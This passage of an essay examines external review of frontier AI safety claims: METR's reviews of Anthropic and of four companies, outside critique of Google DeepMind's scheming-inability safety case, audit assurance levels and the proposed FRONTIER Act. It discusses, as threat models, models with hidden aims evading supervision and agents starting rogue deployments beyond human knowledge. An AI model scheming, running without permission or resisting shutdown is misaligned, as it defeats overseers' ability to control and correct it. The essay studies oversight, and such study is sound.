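A true safety claim can therefore rest on a poor argument, just as Clifford's shipowner could have been right about his ship without good evidence. If Anthropic had learned only that METR agreed with its conclusion, it might have used the same survey for the next model. The survey could then have given the same reassuring result even if that model had a 45 per cent chance of replacing Anthropic's researchers. METR recommended adding an answer such as "less than 1 per cent", asking more people and using neutral wording.

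The timing also limited what the review could do. METR began work in March, when customers were already using Opus 4.6, and was persuaded partly because nothing had gone wrong since. A reviewer who had to decide before release would not have had that evidence. METR found Anthropic's unpublished evidence, which included examples of the model's mistakes, useful but not sufficient.

### How reviewers narrowed Google DeepMind's claim

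METR could ask Anthropic questions. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had much less contact with the company. It clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe, as Leveson recommends, to counter the bias of the people who wrote the case.

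Google DeepMind had argued that a model with hidden aims of its own would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm under ordinary supervision. The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with privileged access made one bad change that ordinary controls failed to stop.

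How much these examples weaken the safety case depends on what counts as "severe harm", which the safety case did not define. The reviewers' own definition included losses above $1 billion, which covers the CrowdStrike failure but not Knight Capital's loss. Google DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and it could argue that neither example qualifies. It could also argue that both were accidents that people noticed quickly, whereas a model pursuing a hidden aim would have to avoid being stopped. The reviewers still have reason to ask for evidence, because the safety case supported its claim about human employees with little more than an intuitive comparison.

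The scope was also unclear. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or across a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Search, Android and Gmail. A model with access to all of these could do harm in far more ways than the tests covered.

The review left Google DeepMind with a much narrower claim, about how the model did on the company's own tests. The outside reviewers reached this result with little more than public documents. They could not find out whether Google DeepMind had better unpublished evidence, and they spent part of their time reconstructing hazard analyses that the company may already have had.

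### A report the companies could not veto

A reviewer with access to a company's secrets normally has to let the company check the review before it is published. In the review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic could remove sensitive material or veto the whole document, but did neither. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a different agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report.

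METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected the second finding to weaken within months as models improved. Companies usually publish more comfortable conclusions about themselves, so this one is some evidence that the editorial independence was real.

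The agreement still gave the companies a good deal of influence. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing before it approved the use of its information. Suppose ten companies join such a project, three have serious problems, and two of those three leave. Readers would see serious problems at one company in eight instead of three in ten. There is no sign that any company left METR's project, but readers cannot rule it out.

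In this respect the older arrangement with Anthropic was better, despite the veto. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the Risk Report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. A reviewer could have both advantages by announcing the participants at the start and keeping control of the text.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but a customer choosing between two developers would want that comparison, and METR has to consider whether both will take part next time. METR stands by its conclusions despite these pressures.

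### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Under Anthropic's policy, an organisation that reviews the company's Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in the company. The people who carry out the review and their superiors may not have one either, and they may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works at Anthropic. Reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. This condition is weak, because an organisation that earned nine-tenths of its income from AI companies could satisfy it. The policy does not say who pays for a review.

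Anthropic picks the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewers receive the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights, and they may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. This gives them more freedom than METR had in its first review. But they see a finished report, and the company promises only "some time" for their questions, so they may have to accept the underlying evidence without checking it.

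A full external review is compulsory only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can request a review at other times but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so for the August 2026 report. Even in a compulsory review, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually approved it. Reviewers have no power to make Anthropic wait, though their comments can embarrass it.

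### Levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much a particular review could have detected. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them about a particular system. At level 2 they see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At level 4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The paper proposes level 1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

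The levels describe confidence in the audit, not the safety of the system, so an auditor could reach level 4 and find that a model is dangerous. The distinction is important when a company has passed. Suppose an auditor finds nothing wrong. If the company was honest with her, the chance that the model is unsafe is 1 per cent, but if it hid something important, the chance is 30 per cent. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it hid something, the overall chance that the model is unsafe is

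0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.025.

More than half of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of deception. More tests like those she has already run could lower the risk by less than one percentage point, while inspecting the company's records might lower it more.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They call for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit. They also propose that audits lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, since a change to a model can make a finding misleading within days. Outside pressure would strengthen audits, for example if governments refused to buy systems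 that had not passed one.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before the US Congress, would make outside review compulsory for the largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Each would have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by a new official in the Department of Commerce. The developer would choose the verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If the developer withheld something important, the verifier would have to say so in its report.

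The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not bury a report or negotiate its wording before officials saw it. The official could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. This resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, but the bill does not make such checks random or routine.

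Verifiers could not stop a release themselves. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a sponsor of the bill, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer objected, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

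In an emergency, therefore, the government would bear the burden of proof, which falls on the developer in a safety case. If a verifier found the evidence inadequate, as METR did for Opus 4.6, it could recommend corrections and publish its doubts. But the Secretary could not suspend the model on that ground, because weak evidence of safety is not a finding of imminent danger. Thiokol's engineers would have been in a similar position, since they could not prove that the seals would fail.

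The bill also requires the verifier to weigh benefits. It defines acceptable mitigation as mitigation sufficient to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This is close to the FDA's test for medical devices, but the definition requires no scientific evidence of the benefits and does not specify whether a developer's profits count. Expertise in testing safeguards also does not qualify a verifier to value a new medicine or a faster economy.

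OpenAI supports the independent audits that the bill would require (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached a vote of the full House.

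| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | A plant's emissions | The state regulator |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Not specified | The Risk Report, almost unredacted | Anthropic |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The developer, under standard terms | Still open | More at each assurance level | Developers, under pressure from buyers and insurers |
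| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer retains the verifier, under funding rules still to come | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |

In all of the AI arrangements, the developer still chooses the reviewer, although one of the changes in Gujarat was to take that choice away from those under review. The reviewers also have no veto, which is easier to defend, because a reviewer who only reports the risk has less reason to bias her estimate towards the decision she prefers. But someone else must then be able to act on the report, as the regulator in Gujarat could.

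### Access and expertise

Critics of outside review can point out that a company that controls access can steer the result. It may show reviewers its best evidence, answer slowly, or not invite the harshest ones back. A legal right to records would remove much of this power. The FRONTIER Act would back that right with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A developer that expected to earn a billion dollars from a three-month delay might not worry about a $90 million fine, but the bill would also let the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance. Reviewers with a right to see records would still need to know what to ask for.

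Few people have the skills to review a safety case. Some reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had never worked on one before, and METR said it lacked the expertise to judge whether AI research was a good early warning for biology or cybersecurity. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for one argument about one model. If five developers each released six models a year, with ten such arguments per model, reviewing them all in the same depth would take 1,200 person-months a year, or 100 people working full time. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many people who understand these systems have worked for the companies or own their shares.

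Reviewers can reduce the work by assessing a company periodically instead of assessing every release, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report. They can also divide the work among specialists, which both Anthropic's policy and the FRONTIER Act allow. A shortage of reviewers is a better reason to review the most dangerous systems first than to let developers check themselves.

### The example of credit ratings

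The most serious objection is capture, in which reviewers come to serve the companies they review. Credit rating agencies are the standard warning. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay investors, but the borrower usually pays for the rating, so a strict agency may lose the borrower's next deal to a competitor.

Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of these agencies. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that rated bundles of loans sold to investors. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented ratings team, and the gap predicted which ratings the agency would later lower. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that borrowers paid and one that investors paid. The two disagreed more when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study used random assignment, so they are weaker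 evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but both found the bias where a financial motive would produce it.

AI verifiers might depend even more on each client. An agency with 1,000 clients paying equal fees loses a thousandth of its income when one leaves. If only five developers were large enough to need a verifier, and one verifier served them all on equal fees, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income. If several verifiers competed for the five, some might have only one client.

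Some reforms address only part of the problem. In 2008 the attorney general of New York reached an agreement with rating agencies that required borrowers to pay for ratings up front. A borrower could then no longer withhold the fee because it disliked the result, but it could still take its next deal to another agency. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits of large developers and bar them from making an auditor's pay depend on the findings, but they could likewise replace an auditor whose findings they disliked.

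The bill has some protections against lenient verifiers. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. This immunity may be necessary to attract verifiers to a field where one mistake could bankrupt them, but it leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main deterrent to leniency. That threat is weak for the rarest disasters, since a careless verifier could keep its licence for years before anything went wrong.

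Congress could go further by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. The bill already provides for fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them, so a levy would not need an entirely new system. But officials might then favour lenient verifiers, especially if they wanted American companies to stay ahead of China. Random assignment from the licensed list, as in Gujarat, would give both officials and developers less opportunity to influence the result by choosing the verifier.
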